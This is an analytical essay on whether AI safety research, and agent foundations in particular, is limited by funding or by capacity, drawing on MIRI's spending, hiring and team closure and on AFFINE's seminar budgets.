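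By 2026, the common diagnosis had reversed again. *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* says that hundreds of millions of dollars are flowing into AI safety research organisations and that grantmakers already struggle to spend what they have. It adds that the largest AI safety group free to lobby without the usual limits on charities spent $310,000 in 2025, while the AI industry spent over $100 million on federal lobbying. The article is a plea for donations to advocacy, and that plea is stronger if research looks well funded. But if its figures are right, advocacy was short of money while research had more than it could easily use.

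### Why a verdict on the whole field isn't enough

The same thing can happen within research. Suppose alignment receives $500 million a year, and a small direction that receives $2 million could use $6 million well. That extra $4 million is less than 1 per cent of the field's funding. A grantmaker who correctly judges that the field can't use another $100 million well could still be wrong to turn this direction away.

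A funding shortage across the field doesn't show whether a particular direction needs money. In 2023, a direction with four busy mentors might have been unable to use more funding, even while good proposals on other topics went unfunded. Deciding who was right in the exchange between Alexander and Muehlhauser wouldn't settle the question for such a direction either, because their examples were established organisations.

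Funders therefore have to assess each research direction separately. Agent foundations is a useful test case because it is small, people disagree strongly about its value, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for years the field's largest employer, has published a good deal about its finances and hiring.

### How small is agent foundations?

In this study of idealised agents, Abram Demski's main research programme is about when an agent that can modify itself will preserve its safety properties. This is hard because the new version may be more intelligent than the old one, which then can't predict in detail what the new version will do. The old version has to trust the new one on general grounds, such as an understanding of its goals. People who want to trust an advanced AI system face much the same difficulty.

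*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted roughly 604 people in technical AI safety. The eight left at agent foundations organisations after MIRI's team closed make up 1.3 per cent of that total. The analysis puts Timaeus under interpretability and the Alignment Research Center under theory, and counting both as agent foundations would raise the share to about 3 per cent. The subject's share of papers is similarly small. A count at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019 found 27 papers on agent foundations among 2,328 on AI safety, although much of the subject's work appears on forums instead.

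There seems to be no published total for the subject's funding. If each of the eight people cost $200,000 a year, the total would be $1.6 million, about 0.3 per cent of what the main funders gave to AI safety in 2025. This is a guess that leaves out people who work alone, and it doesn't explain why the subject is small.

### What MIRI did with its money

MIRI's records show that unspent money is easy to misinterpret. In 2017, MIRI decided to hire about ten researchers over two years, mostly software engineers. It expected its use of extra money to grow in proportion to the number of researchers it hired, and warned that hiring them would be "by no means an easy" problem (MIRI, 2017).

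MIRI nearly met its hiring goal. By the end of 2019 it had added eight people, with a ninth due in February, for a total of 20 (MIRI, 2019). Many recruits first attended one of its four-and-a-half-day workshops, with all expenses paid. The newest four included a software engineer who had worked at Google and OpenAI and a student about to graduate in mathematics, so at least some of the money brought in new people.

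MIRI had expected to spend $3.5 million in 2019 if its hiring succeeded, but it spent around $6 million. Some of the difference may have gone to higher pay, but workshops and other staff cost money too, so these totals can't show how strongly researchers responded to salaries.

The table combines these figures with those from MIRI (2018), from MIRI (2024) and from the strategy update that MIRI published in January 2024.

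| Year | Spending | Reserves | Research staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $3.5 million | about 1.5 years | hiring under way |
| 2019 | about $6 million | aimed for 1.25 to 1.5 years | 20, counting one due to start |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | not given | agent foundations team the same size as before |
| 2024 | $5.6 million, projected | $16 million, just over two years | agent foundations team closed |

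MIRI announced in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) that a cryptocurrency investor had given it $15.6 million in May 2021, by far its largest donation at the time. In 2022, MIRI spent less than in any other year from 2019 to 2023. Someone who saw only the accounts would probably conclude that MIRI couldn't find researchers to hire.

MIRI gives another explanation. In December 2020, it wrote that the research push it began in 2017, a set of engineering-heavy projects separate from agent foundations, had "largely failed" because MIRI's leaders no longer had enough hope in it. MIRI then began to scale back. It also wrote of the agent foundations team that "we didn't put any effort into trying to expand the team". The donor had also limited MIRI's spending from the gift to $2.5 million a year for four years, leaving about $5.6 million for 2025.

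MIRI's reserves are poor evidence about how many people could do agent foundations research, because MIRI likes to hold at least two years of spending and has stopped trying to grow that research. It recently roughly tripled its reserves, with $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). This increase is even less relevant, because MIRI's priorities are now policy and public communication.

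MIRI's success in hiring is also only partial evidence. It hired eight people in two years, which shows that a well-funded group could attract able people to unusual alignment research, but most of the planned posts were for engineers, and theorists may have been much harder to find. MIRI often sent applicants to another organisation, Redwood Research, if they didn't fit what it called its "far more unusual and constrained research niches".

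### Experienced researchers without funding

Better evidence comes from what happened after MIRI closed the team in 2024. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski wrote that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. He had lost much of his research time that year to the decision about the team, then to grant applications and job hunting. He asked readers for monthly donations, and a commenter pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest level then offered to earn a salary.

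The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former members of the team. According to a comment under MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, it received only relatively small amounts, and people were still applying for funding individually.

A capacity limit doesn't explain this, because these people needed no mentor and had a list of problems to work on. Demski was looking for money in a year when Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million to AI safety. At least for a few salaries, funders either made a mistake or judged, perhaps rightly, that the work had low value.

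MIRI's leaders leaned towards the second view. They considered keeping the team as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella but decided against it. Someone at MIRI explained in the comments that the leadership didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The commenter personally thought it was good that the research existed. MIRI had led this research for years, so its opinion deserves weight.

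But MIRI's pessimism was partly about time. It thought alignment research in general was moving far too slowly to prevent disaster, and wanted governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. In the earlier example, this amounts to lowering the 0.9. One commenter found it odd that MIRI was dropping research that might be needed during a halt, since the point of a halt is to use the extra time. If MIRI gets the halt, the later return on agent foundations rises again.

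### Did a call bring good applicants?

In 2026, AFFINE offered 30 people a month of study near Prague, with food and housing paid for, but it did not yet have money for stipends. Its announcement, *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*, listed 12 mentors, including Demski, with more to come. Bagiński and Roberts explained in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar* that the organisers added an online version because so many people applied.

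The response is some evidence against the idea that nobody wants to enter or teach the subject. But the announcements don't include the number or quality of the applicants, and the seminar covered more than agent foundations. A month is also a small commitment for both mentors and students. In *AFFINE event prep*, the organisers asked for money to plan what came next and listed finding mentors as one of the tasks.

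The AFFINE organiser Mateusz Bagiński also helped to give an insider's view of how a research direction's returns might vary with funding. The funding proposal *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* estimated what share of the project's full value each budget would achieve.

| Total budget | Share of full value | Value added per extra $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 6% | 3.0 points |
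| $130,000 | 9% | 0.3 points |
| $180,000, enough for a seminar | 44% | 7.0 points |
| $240,000, with a minimal fellowship | 70% | 4.3 points |
| $1,616,000, with a full fellowship | 100% | 0.2 points |

The return rises sharply once there is enough money for a seminar, then drops. The organisers estimate that each dollar beyond $240,000 achieves about one-twentieth as much as each dollar just before that point. A funder who stopped at $130,000 would miss the most useful $50,000. These figures are guesses about one project, and another group could start a second seminar.

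### Do funders neglect theory?

Supporters of theoretical work think its small budget reflects how funders choose. One critic of Coefficient Giving says it funds research that reviewers can assess easily and that academics can do without understanding the hardest problems. Coefficient Giving apparently plans for AI systems to do much of the later alignment research. The critic thinks somebody must first understand the questions well enough to ask those systems for the right thing, and that this takes theory. Promising people who would prefer theory take other work because that is where the jobs are. The critic had recently met two who had more or less burned out as a result.

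*AFFINE a retrospective* also blames short programmes. Most expect results within months, and in an unsettled subject the only reliable way to produce something that quickly is to settle too early on an existing framing of the problem. Newcomers who might have done useful work on the foundations move to easier, less important questions. A rise in applications to such programmes would then hide the neglect of foundational work. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, by a grantmaker who gave that organisation $25,000, makes the milder case that basic research is unlikely to succeed but might be critical if more practical approaches fail.

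Others think few people can do this work or judge it. A grantmaker on the funding site Manifund wasn't sure that paying talented young researchers for one to three years would help, even with far more money available, if they had no adequate mentor and no way to learn whether their ideas were any good. MIRI's reports suggest how hard the work can be to judge. In 2019, its director described progress as feeling less confused each week, which an outside funder could hardly check, and was disappointed that this had not yet led to more exciting results.

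In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*, a participant argues that it would be a mistake to demand a clear path to impact from all work, since many great scientists had none. That may be true, but without such a path, funders have little basis for judging the work. The lack of a clear path could therefore explain both why funders neglect this research and why they would struggle to spend money on it well.

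Secrecy probably worsened the shortage of people who could judge the research. For several years, MIRI kept most of its newer research private by default, so outsiders couldn't learn from the results or find mistakes in them. Demski felt burned out by highly secretive work and thinks the lack of outside feedback slowed the research considerably. The subject's capacity may therefore have been limited partly by how MIRI, its main employer, worked, and more money wouldn't have changed that.

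There is fairly good evidence that the field could use roughly the first million dollars a year, enough to employ five experienced researchers at $200,000 each. In 2024 such people were available and short of money, and Resolution has since hired several of them. The evidence that it could use a second million is much weaker. No funder seems to have offered people outside agent foundations several years of well-paid work in it and then published how many applied, how good they were and who judged them. Without those results, nobody can say whether there are another five researchers to hire.
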